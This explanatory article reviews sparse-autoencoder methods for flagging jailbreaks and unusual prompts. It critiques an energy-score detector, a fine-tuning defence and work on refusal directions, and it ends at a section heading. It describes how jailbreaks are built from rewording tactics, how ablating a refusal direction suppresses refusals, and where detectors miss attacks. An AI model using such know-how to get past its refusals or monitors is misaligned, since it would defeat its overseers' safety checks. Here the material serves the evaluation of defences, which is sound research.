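# Limits of sparse-autoencoder safety diagnostics: what to check before deployment

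## What a sparse autoencoder measures and how it is used to flag prompts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active features. Researchers train SAEs on large language models mainly to find out what the features stand for. One feature may respond to text about food, another to text in French. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) helped start this line of research. Within a year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

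Safety researchers have since tried using SAEs to flag prompts. If the list of features describes what a model is processing, an unusual list may indicate an unusual or dangerous prompt. One target is the jailbreak, which *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) defines as a harmful request transformed so that a model trained to refuse it complies. Some attacks wrap the request in a template, and others reword it entirely. The other target is out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is any input unlike the data on which developers built or tested the system. Many OOD inputs are harmless.

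### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in turn takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector in the stream for one token after a given layer, and it has hundreds to tens of thousands of entries.

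A single entry of that vector means very little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as the usual explanation of how a model represents more concepts than it has neurons: the model stores each concept as a combination of many neurons. An SAE is an attempt to separate these combined concepts. Training one requires a large set of activations but no labels.

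### From activation to features and back

In the notation of Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, an encoder turns the activation x into a feature vector z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

W has one row for each feature and b has one number for each feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature in activation space, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. The vector z is much longer than x, but most of its entries should be zero. Training looks for the W, b and D that minimise

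‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error penalizes poor reconstruction. The L1 term, which is the sum of the feature strengths, penalizes having many active features or large strengths. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The columns of D must have length 1. Otherwise, halving W and b and doubling D would halve the L1 term without changing the reconstruction.

For example, suppose a toy SAE has three-dimensional activations and five features, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (−0.6, −0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, −0.8). The rows of W are the same five vectors, and every entry of b is −0.5. The SAE receives two activations of about the same length, an ordinary one close to one of the directions and an odd one that points somewhere between them.

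| | Ordinary activation | Odd activation |
|---|---|---|
| x | (3, 0.2, 0.1) | (1.5, 2, −2) |
| Wx + b | (2.5, −0.3, −0.4, −2.46, −0.46) | (1, 1.5, −2.5, −3, 2.3) |
| z | (2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1.5, 0, 0, 2.3) |
| x̂ | (2.5, 0, 0) | (1, 2.88, −1.84) |
| L0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.30 | 1.05 |

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in z. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂, so for the ordinary activation it is 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. The SAE uses three features for the odd activation and only one for the ordinary activation, but still reconstructs the odd one less accurately.

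Each token in a prompt has its own z, so a developer has to decide whether to count features at the last token, average the count over tokens, or count every distinct feature that appears anywhere in the prompt. Raw reconstruction error also depends on the size of a model's activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always predicting the mean activation.

### How SAEs keep the list short

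The L1 penalty is also known to shrink features that should be active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to ReLU, because silencing weak false positives requires lowering the bias, which also weakens the true positives. In the toy SAE, the bias of −0.5 removed the stray 0.2 and 0.1 from the ordinary activation, but it also cut the genuine 3 to 2.5.

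The JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. With thresholds of 0.5 and no bias, the ordinary activation yields a feature strength of 3, and its error falls from 0.30 to 0.05. Training penalizes L0 itself. Because L0 is a count, it has no slope for training to follow, so the method estimates one from values close to the threshold.

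A TopK SAE, the variant Gao and colleagues use, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance. With k = 1, the toy SAE would keep the 2.5 for the ordinary activation and the 2.3 for the odd one. L0 is then 1 for both and can't distinguish them, but the reconstruction error rises to 2.66 for the odd activation.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosens that rule by applying it to a whole batch. For n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest values overall, so the number kept can vary between inputs while the average stays at k. If the two toy activations are in one batch with k = 2, one keeps one value and the other keeps three. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

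The SAE variant matters when using L0 as a signal. Suresh and colleagues use only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, excluding TopK and BatchTopK, because they need unconstrained L0 counts. A developer who downloads a ready-made SAE should check its type before measuring L0.

### Anomaly scores, classifiers and named features

Suresh and colleagues argue that if the SAE has learned to approximate the model's usual activations well, an unusual input should need more features, leave a larger reconstruction error, or both. In information-theoretic terms, it should take more bits to describe. They add the two signals to get an anomaly score, which they call an energy score, that gives most weight to rare features.

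An anomaly detector of this kind is fitted only to normal or safe inputs. The developer records the scores of many such inputs, sets a cut-off (say, two standard deviations above their mean) and flags any input that scores beyond it. This means nobody has to collect examples of attacks that do not exist yet. But the test is narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) frames it as a yes-or-no decision about whether a sample comes from the training distribution. The paper distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change, from semantic shift, where the relation between inputs and their correct labels changes. A prompt full of typos is a covariate shift because its spelling is unfamiliar but its correct answer is unchanged.

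An SAE probe is a classifier on SAE features, and it needs examples of harm. The developer labels prompts as harmful or harmless and fits a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted strengths and converts the sum to a probability. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues built SAE probes to recognise prompts about biological weapons. They had to choose between using the features at the last token and using each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. They also tried giving the classifier the residual x − x̂, in case the SAE had failed to reconstruct something useful. For the odd toy activation, the residual is (0.5, −0.88, −0.16), which is not negligible. An SAE probe is easier to inspect than most classifiers because a person can look up the features with the largest weights and see which texts activate them.

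One can also skip the classifier and work with named features. A developer finds a feature that seems to stand for, say, dangerous pathogens, and then either watches it or turns it down to change what the model does. The turning down is easy to get wrong. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn against simply replacing the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, because that also throws away everything the SAE failed to rebuild. Their alternative changes only the edited part:

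x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the feature vector after the edit. Switching off the fifth feature of the odd activation in this way gives (1.5, 0.62, −0.16). The careless version gives (1, 1.5, 0), so any change in the model's behaviour could come from either the edit or the damage.

Watching a single feature can miss relevant prompts, because an SAE may split a concept over several features, or a specialised feature may absorb cases that belong to a broader one. For example, a feature labelled "pathogens" can stay at zero on a prompt about anthrax even though the model's activation still encodes the topic.

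### What an SAE detector has to beat

The obvious alternative is a raw linear probe, the same logistic regression fitted to x instead of z, which needs no SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues hold that any SAE probe should be compared with a raw probe that has access to the same information. This is fair because z is computed from x and so cannot contain anything that x lacks. An SAE probe can still perform better if the features make the useful pattern easier to learn from few examples, or if the pattern holds up better on new data.

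For anomaly scores the standard alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the mean μ of the normal data, scaled by how much those data vary in each direction:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal data. A shift of 2 counts as a distance of 1 along a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 2 and as a distance of 4 where the standard deviation is 0.5. Computing this distance also requires only activations.

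A text classifier, such as Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, uses the prompt text instead of the main model's activations. It can therefore protect a model whose internals the developer cannot access, but it is an additional model to run on every prompt, whereas a probe reuses activations that the main model already computes. Anthropic has tested linear probes as a way to reduce the extra computation that safety classifiers require.

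Researchers compare these detectors by measuring two rates at a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If the detector flags every prompt that scores above 0.45, it flags one of the two harmful prompts and one of the three harmless ones, so its true positive rate is 1/2 and its false positive rate is 1/3.

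AUROC (also written AUC) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. In the example, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a deployed detector runs at one threshold, usually one that flags very few harmless prompts. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at that threshold.

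### What these detectors take for granted

A good score on a test set supports a decision to deploy only if several further things are true.

- The SAE's training text covers the traffic. An SAE forms features for what its training text contains. Bussmann and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs on web text cut into pieces of at most 128 tokens, which is some distance from a long conversation with a chatbot. Formatting counts too: Bricken, Marcus and colleagues stress that the data for the model, the SAE and the classifier must agree on whether to include the tags that mark human and assistant turns.
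- The result survives another dictionary size or random seed. Dictionary size, the number of features, is the developer's choice, and two SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting weights learn different features. Suresh and colleagues accept this and rely on overall measures that should depend less on any single feature. A detector built on a few named features has no such cushion.
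- The safety signal survives compression. The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and short lists, and it contains no term for harm. If a small component of the activation separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, dropping it costs the SAE almost nothing, just as the toy SAE dropped the 0.2 and the 0.1.
- The test datasets resemble deployment. Harmful and harmless prompts often come from different collections, with different lengths, styles and topics. A classifier can score well by learning to tell the collections apart.
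- The recipe works on other models. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains a separate SAE for each model and shares no features between them. Typical activation sizes differ by a factor of up to about 34 across its six models, so even λ does not carry over. What can transfer is the procedure, and each new model needs its own fitting and its own test.
- Unusual means harmful. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds this into its method, which trains an ordinary autoencoder on safe inputs alone and treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of attack. Yet a harmless question in a rare dialect may be just as hard to reconstruct, and a dangerous request in plain English may be easy.

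## A score for unusual inputs, tested on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B

Suresh and colleagues presented their energy score in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their summary for lay readers describes a tool for auditing a language model in real time, before it starts to answer. In their tests, the score worked well on a small model trained only on clean children's stories, with typos as the unusual input. They also studied jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, but they reported only feature counts for those, not energy scores. A developer who wants to catch jailbreaks therefore can't rely on the typo results.

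### The formula

For an activation x with feature vector z, the score is

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training set, so this term is about 1 for a typical training activation. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i was active. The sum runs over all features, but inactive features add nothing because their zᵢ is 0.

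Using the natural logarithm, a feature with strength 2 contributes the following:

| pᵢ | log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ) | Contribution at zᵢ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 9.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −2.20 | −4.39 |

Rare features raise the score and very common ones lower it, so the two can cancel. For example, a feature with p = 0.9 and a strength of about 4.2 would offset the 9.19 from the rare feature.

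Suresh and colleagues don't derive the logarithm, but it fits their idea that an unusual input takes more bits to describe. If features switch on and off independently, the most efficient code uses −log pᵢ to record that feature i is on and −log(1 − pᵢ) to record that it is off. Switching the feature on therefore adds log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) to the description's length. Summing this over the active features gives the extra length compared with an input that activates no features.

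Multiplying by zᵢ breaks the correspondence, because a feature that is twice as strong now adds twice as much to the score, however normal that strength is. In the toy SAE from the previous section, setting s = 0.30 and p = 0.2 for every feature gives a weight of 1.39. The ordinary activation then correctly scores lower than the odd one, 4.47 against 10.15. But doubling the ordinary activation to (6, 0.4, 0.2) raises its score to 9.12, although it still points in the same direction and uses the same single feature.

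The formula is also undefined for a feature that never fired in training, since pᵢ = 0 puts a zero in the denominator. Large dictionaries often contain such "dead" features, and a novelty detector should flag an input that suddenly activates one. Suresh and colleagues describe no fix. A common one is to add one to both the count of examples with the feature on and the count with it off. With a million training examples, a feature that never fired then gets a weight of about 13.8. Because this weight depends on the number of training examples, that number should be reported alongside any energy scores.

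Another problem is the balance between the weighted feature count and the error term. Suresh and colleagues say their normalisation puts both on a similar scale, but the mean score of clean stories in their small model is 527.9, while the error term has a median of 1. Unless a few tokens have enormous errors, nearly the whole score comes from the features. When half the words have typos, the mean rises by 40.8 to 568.7, and the error term would have to grow about fortyfold to explain that rise by itself. The paper gives no results for either term on its own. A developer should test them separately, because the feature count may be enough without the error term.

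### Typos in children's stories

Clearly out-of-distribution text is hard to find for a model trained on much of the internet, so Suresh and colleagues train their own model, an eight-layer version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters. They train it on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote, which contains essentially no typos. A typo can't change how the model splits a word into tokens, because it reads one character at a time. They then train an SAE for each layer on activations from the same stories.

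The unusual inputs are stories in which a chosen percentage of the words have one typo each. A typo can be a swap of two neighboring letters, a letter from a nearby key or wrong capitalization, none of which changes the word's length. Wrong capitalization can be a bigger change than "typo" suggests, because it can invert the case of a whole word, which changes every token in that word for a character-level model.

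As predicted, the number of distinct features that a story activates in layer 6 grows with the percentage of misspelled words. The growth is almost linear and reaches nearly 30% when every word has a typo. These figures are averages over 50 stories, each with 50 random sets of typos.

For detection, Suresh and colleagues compare the energy score with the Mahalanobis distance and with entropy, a measure based on how uncertain the model is. The figures are AUROCs for telling misspelled stories from clean ones:

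| Score | 20% of words with typos | 80% of words with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

At 80% typos the task is easy, and the Mahalanobis distance nearly solves it without an SAE. The comparison at 20% typos is more useful. There the energy score has a modest lead, though the paper gives no confidence interval for it. The two scores are also nearly uncorrelated at that level (−0.07), so they seem to detect different things. A detector that combines them might beat both, but Suresh and colleagues don't test one.

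Suresh and colleagues also test cut-offs at different numbers of standard deviations (σ) above the mean score of clean text. They report results for layer 6 at 80% typos:

| Threshold above the mean | Clean text flagged | Misspelled text flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 29.7% | 100.0% | 85.2% |
| 1.0σ | 14.8% | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| 1.5σ | 6.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| 2.0σ | 2.3% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
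| 2.5σ | 0.9% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| 3.0σ | 0.2% | 88.6% | 94.2% |

The false positive rates are close to those of a bell curve, which has 2.3% of its area beyond 2σ. A developer can therefore aim for a given false positive rate using clean text alone.

There is no such table for 20% typos, but a rough estimate is possible. If the clean and misspelled scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.815 means their averages are about 1.27σ apart. The 2σ threshold would then catch only about 23% of the misspelled stories. A lower threshold would catch more, but Suresh and colleagues note that the best setting depends on the type and strength of the shift, which the developer of a deployed system doesn't know in advance.

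### Stability across seeds and layers

Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs from three other random starts to test whether the energy score depends on an SAE's random starting weights. The score distributions were nearly identical. They show this in plots and don't give an AUROC for each SAE, but the result supports their claim that the score doesn't depend on any particular feature.

The check across layers is weaker. They classified stories as clean or misspelled using each of the eight layers, and measured agreement between layers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.866 to 0.984. High agreement is expected here because they ran the test at 80% typos, where nearly every classification is correct. Two detectors that are each right 98.8% of the time must agree on at least 97.6% of the stories, which guarantees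 a kappa of about 0.95 when half the stories are misspelled. Agreement at 20% typos, where the detectors make many mistakes, would be far more informative.

The SAE's size is also unclear, because the main text gives 4,096 features and an appendix table gives 2,048. The second term of the score is a sum over features, so a threshold for one size may not fit another. Suresh and colleagues did not vary the number of features or the SAE's training text.

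The unusual inputs also vary in kind. Passages from Shakespeare have a mean energy score of 600.4, and more modern poems average 558.0. By this score, correctly spelled Shakespeare is further from normal than a story with typos in half its words. That makes sense for a measure of distance from TinyStories, but flagging Shakespeare would be a false positive in a safety alarm.

The score may be more useful for choosing training data. Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelled stories into ten equal bins by energy score and fine-tuned GPT-2 on one bin at a time. At 80% typos, training on the best bin gave a loss 3.2% lower than training on the lowest-energy bin. The difference was 1.9% when they sorted by Mahalanobis distance and 0.3% when they sorted by entropy. Because each percentage is relative to that method's own lowest bin, these results show that the energy score ranks the stories well,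 but not that it leads to the lowest loss overall.

### Typos in front of larger models

Suresh and colleagues next added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. With typos in only 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.1% to 74.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although its reasoning often mentioned the typo. The number of active features in Llama rose with the number of typos. The researchers conclude that typos make the model activate spurious features, and they link these features to the loss of accuracy.

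Some of that loss may occur because models have memorized MMLU questions and typos interfere with recognizing them. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to avoid questions found in training data. Llama's accuracy there fell from 53.7% to 46.3% with typos in 75% of the words. They call the trend similar but somewhat dampened, which understates the difference, since Llama lost twice as many points on the original exam with typos in 5% of the words.

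In both tests, accuracy and feature count change together because both depend on the typo rate. For the count to predict errors, Llama would also have to do worse on questions that activate more extra features than others with the same typo rate. The paper only compares averages, so it doesn't show whether this happens, but anyone with the model and the SAE could check.

Suresh and colleagues computed energy scores for Llama on TinyStories. The mean score was 771.8 for clean stories and 858.9 for stories with typos in 80% of the words. The two distributions overlapped more than they had in GPT-2, and no AUROC was reported. They attribute the overlap to Llama's broad training data, which must have included many typos. The SAE may also have contributed, because it was trained on chat logs, and even a clean children's story is unusual compared with those.

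### Successful and failed jailbreaks

The jailbreaks come from WildJailbreak, a dataset that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced. Language models generated the attacks by rewriting plainly harmful requests using two to seven tactics, such as adding a disclaimer or disguising the request as humor. The tactics came from real users in two large collections of chat logs, one of which, LMSYS-Chat-1M, is also the training text of the SAE in this experiment. The SAE's training data may therefore have included some of these tactics, which weakens the case for treating the attacks as out-of-distribution.

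Suresh and colleagues gave 9,938 of these attacks to Llama and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, grade each response from 1 to 5. They counted a grade of 3 or more as a successful jailbreak, which gave 4,571 successes and 5,367 failures. This threshold is low, since a response can get a 3 without being glaringly inappropriate. No human checked the grades.

They then took Llama's layer 19 activation at the last token of each prompt and passed it through a ready-made SAE with 65,536 features from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They picked the 100 features most correlated with jailbreak success. Successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these on average, and failed ones activated 5.3. Suresh and colleagues interpret the additional features as a kind of camouflage that helps keep the model from refusing.

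They also call the 100 features almost entirely exclusive to successful jailbreaks. But the failed ones activate more than half as many.

How Suresh and colleagues chose the features is a bigger concern. They mention no separate set of prompts for the selection, so they appear to have picked the features and compared the groups on the same data, which guarantees a gap between the groups. If they had picked the 100 features most correlated with failure, the failed jailbreaks would have scored higher.

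Luck probably can't explain the whole difference, however. If the features had nothing to do with success, the best 100 out of 65,536 would still show correlations of about 0.03 across this many prompts. For features that are active as often as these, that would produce a gap of at most about 1.7 features, while the reported gap is 4.9. Suresh and colleagues also find that successful jailbreaks have a higher total L0, which doesn't depend on selecting features, though they show this only in a plot. The size of any real difference is uncertain, but it could be measured by picking the features on one half of the prompts and counting them on the other half.

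The feature count is a weak detector. Suresh and colleagues used it in a one-class support vector machine, an anomaly detector that draws a boundary around normal examples. It correctly classified 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks and 68.0% of the failed ones. Its overall accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 54% for always guessing "failed". If the count was of the 100 selected features, the detector also depended on the labels, which an anomaly detector isn't supposed to need.

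### What the extra features might stand for

Every prompt in this experiment is an attack. Suresh and colleagues say they want to understand how effective jailbreaks get past a model's defenses, not how attacks differ from harmless prompts. But a deployed detector has to tell attacks from harmless prompts, and the experiment includes no harmless prompts, so it can't measure a false positive rate.

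The omission also leaves open a much simpler explanation, that the extra features appear when Llama is about to answer. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models, including Llama 3 8B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes a few markers that the chat format adds after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, the activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the whole input they clustered by whether the model refused. There, harmful requests that the model accepted were close to harmless requests that it accepted.

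Suresh and colleagues use the final token of the prompt but don't specify whether the prompt includes the markers. If it does, their "successful" and "failed" groups may differ mainly in whether Llama is about to answer or refuse. Refusals tend to start in the same few ways, while answers can start in many more, so preparing an answer may well take more features, even for a recipe or a poem.

Besides its attacks, WildJailbreak has 78,706 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. One test would be to select the harmless prompts that Llama answers and count how many of the 100 features they activate. If the number is around ten, the features track answering, and an alarm based on them would go off during ordinary use. A number around five or lower would suggest that the features are related to successful attacks.

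Goodfire removed toxic features from its Llama 3.1 8B SAE before releasing it. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of features removed at about 30%, including dead features. Most of the harmful features removed involved graphic descriptions of crimes. Suresh and colleagues are therefore studying harmful requests with an SAE that lacks many of the features for harmful content.

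Goodfire did not build its Llama 3.1 8B SAE to detect unusual prompts. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports evaluations of sparsity, reconstruction and steering (changing the model's output by turning features up, for instance to make it talk like a pirate), but none that test this ability. Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for the features it removed, and a developer who plans to build a detector on this SAE should request them.

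### Fine-tuning the difference away

Suresh and colleagues also used the SAE to make Llama harder to jailbreak. They calculated the average feature strengths at the last token of failed jailbreaks, then fine-tuned Llama so that successful jailbreaks would produce similar strengths. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, in this case in the attention blocks before layer 19.

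After a single pass through the training data, the share of successful jailbreaks on 1,988 test prompts fell from 46% to 7%. This drop shows that the activations at this point affect what Llama does next, which the feature counts alone could not show.

Suresh and colleagues report 8,012 training prompts and 1,988 test prompts, which add up to 10,000, or 62 more than the 9,938 they say they had. The training figure is probably a mistake, since 80% of 9,938 is 7,950. They also report that 90.39% of the originally successful jailbreaks in the test set now fail. That would leave about 88 that still succeed, but a 7% success rate on the test set means about 139. If both figures are right, the fine-tuned model complies with roughly 50 prompts that the original refused.

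It is less clear how much the SAE contributed. The procedure pushes the model toward the state it is in when it refuses, and the model then refuses. One could do the same with the raw activations, or train the model on examples of refusals. Suresh and colleagues compare their method with neither, so the result doesn't show that the SAE features are needed.

Suresh and colleagues also applied the method to reading-comprehension questions about passages from a speech recognition system, which contained transcription errors. Aligning the features of each faulty passage with those of clean passages raised the share of exactly correct answers from 49.5% to 58.3%. But the share also rose on the clean passages, from 60.0% to 67.9%. The gap between clean and faulty passages shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6, so most of the improvement must come from something other than repairing the damage from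 transcription errors.

### Whether the jailbreak defense would carry over

The training and test prompts for the jailbreak defense come from the same dataset, so they use the same tactics and were written by the same models. *WildTeaming at Scale* shows how misleading tests on such similar prompts can be. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions together with different parts of WildJailbreak, then tested each model on several kinds of prompts. These included DAN ("Do Anything Now") attacks, which are jailbreak templates written by people, and XSTest, which includes harmless questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones.

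| | General instructions only | With harmful attacks added | With all of WildJailbreak's prompt types added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 71.0% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| DAN attacks that succeed | 66.0% | 44.3% | 14.0% |
| Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | 0.8% | 54.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 8.4% | 7.2% | 8.8% |

WildJailbreak attacks almost never succeeded against the model in the middle column, but 44.3% of the DAN attacks still did. The model also refused more than half of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. This problem did not show up on XSTest, where refusals fell slightly.

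Suresh and colleagues used a different model and a different training method, so their Llama may not have the same problem. But they also trained only on attacks, and their tests could not have revealed the problem. They checked general ability with MMLU, where accuracy fell by 0.09 points. They checked for excessive refusals with OR-Bench, which, like XSTest, consists of harmless prompts that look harmful. The refusal rate there went from 3.5% before fine-tuning to 3.0% after.

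OR-Bench is also an easy test for this model. *FalseReject* (2025) reports the same 3.5% refusal rate for the original Llama 3.1 8B on OR-Bench, but 48.1% on its own harmless prompts. *OR-Bench* (2024) comes in a full version with 80,000 prompts and a hard version with 1,000, and Suresh and colleagues don't specify which one they used. The harmless jailbreak-style prompts in WildJailbreak would have been a better choice. One of the attacks that the fine-tuned model now refuses asks for a fictional dialogue in which a pupil spreads rumors about a classmate, which a novelist might also request.

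Finally, Suresh and colleagues compare their method with Llama Prompt Guard 2, which flagged only 48.3% of the same attacks. They take this to mean that the classifier misses many successful jailbreaks, but the figure covers failed attacks too, and Prompt Guard is meant to detect something narrower than harmful requests. Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether it is harmful or likely to work. The request for a dialogue about rumors contains no such attempt, so by this definition Prompt Guard would be right not to flag it.

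Meta reports that, on its private benchmark, the classifier catches 97.5% of English attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The gap between this figure and 48.3% shows how much the result depends on the choice of attacks. A fine-tuned model that refuses more often isn't a detector. The closest thing to one in the jailbreak experiment is the support vector machine, which caught 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks but also flagged 32% of the failed ones. A fair comparison would test both detectors on the same attacks and harmless prompts, with thresholds set to the same false positive rate.

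## The refusal direction and the text the autoencoder was trained on

Goodfire trained the SAE in the jailbreak experiment on chat logs, but many public SAEs are trained on web text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested how much this choice matters by training an SAE on each kind of text for the same small chat model. They then checked how well each SAE captured the direction in activation space that controls whether the model refuses a request. The web SAE needed more than 32 features to capture this direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

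### How to compute a refusal direction

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) credits Arditi and colleagues (2024) with showing that a single direction can steer a chat model toward or away from refusing. To find the direction, researchers give the model harmful and harmless instructions, record the activation at the last token of each, and subtract the averages:

r = mean(x for harmful instructions) − mean(x for harmless instructions)

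The last token is a chat-format marker that comes just before the model's answer. Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of instructions.

To test whether the direction matters, researchers remove it from the activations and see whether the model still refuses. If u is r scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

x′ = x − (u·x)u

They apply this edit at every token and every layer, so that no part of the model can use the direction.

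An SAE gives its own version of r. Kissane and colleagues replaced each activation with its reconstruction and subtracted the averages again. Any constant that the decoder adds cancels out, which leaves

r̂ = D(mean(z for harmful instructions) − mean(z for harmless instructions))

The difference in brackets has one entry per feature, and a large entry means that feature is much stronger on one kind of instruction than on the other.

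An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still lose r. Suppose the toy SAE from the first section receives (3, 0.2, 0.4) for a harmful request and (3, 0.2, 0) for a harmless one. The true difference is (0, 0, 0.4). But the bias of −0.5 sets the third feature to zero, so both reconstructions are (2.5, 0, 0) and r̂ is zero. The reconstruction error for the harmful request is 0.45, only about 5% of the activation's squared length.

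### Web text against chats

The model was Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Both SAEs read its middle layer, had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens. The web text came from the Pile, a large public corpus, and the chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kissane and colleagues put every Pile text into Qwen's chat format, as if a user had sent it, so the web SAE also learned from the format's markers. But in its training data those markers usually came after an article or code, and rarely after a request.

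The chat SAE's r̂ was much closer to r in direction, and also closer in length. To compare how many features each SAE needed, Kissane and colleagues ranked the features by the size of their entry in the difference above, then refitted the weights of the top k by linear regression to match r. In this test, one chat feature did about as well as 32 web features.

The chat SAE's top features were also easier to interpret. Two of the top three were active on the markers after a harmful request, and the third on the markers after a harmless one. The web SAE had a similar feature for harmless requests, but its other two top features seemed to have little to do with refusal. One was active mostly at the end of the assistant's responses, and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

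Kissane and colleagues then took the feature closest to r from each SAE, removed its direction from the model, and tested the model on 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Removing the chat feature prevented more refusals than removing the web feature, and slightly more than removing r itself. They counted only refusals, and note that the answers from such a small model were often not very competent.

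The steering result is weaker evidence about the SAEs than the other tests are. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that several kinds of refusal have different directions, but that steering along any of them is similarly effective at making the model refuse more. A feature can therefore steer refusal well without closely matching r.

Kissane and colleagues think the web SAE did worse because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, while text about harmful things is common. The SAE has only 32,768 features, and using one for a rare pattern reduces its overall error less than using it for a common one. The web feature closest to r was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they appeared in the instruction. A detector based on it would probably also flag a question about the history of terrorism.

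The study's main weakness is that it covers one small model, with a single SAE for each condition, so the figure of 32 could change with another random start. The ranking is probably more reliable. An SAE trained only on the chat instructions, with a quarter as many tokens, still reconstructed r better than the web SAE, and so did a chat-text SAE trained on the base model's activations. Krzyzanowski had earlier found that a web-text SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B spread the refusal direction over many features.

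Spreading r over many features matters less for an SAE probe, which can add up 32 features as easily as one.

Even a perfect refusal feature would be a poor jailbreak detector. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* treats the presence of the refusal direction as a sign of refusal and its absence as a sign of compliance. A successful jailbreak gets the model to comply, and *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* describes attack suffixes that suppress the same mechanism. An alarm on the refusal feature would therefore mostly catch attacks the model already resists.

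### Chat and safety data in later SAEs

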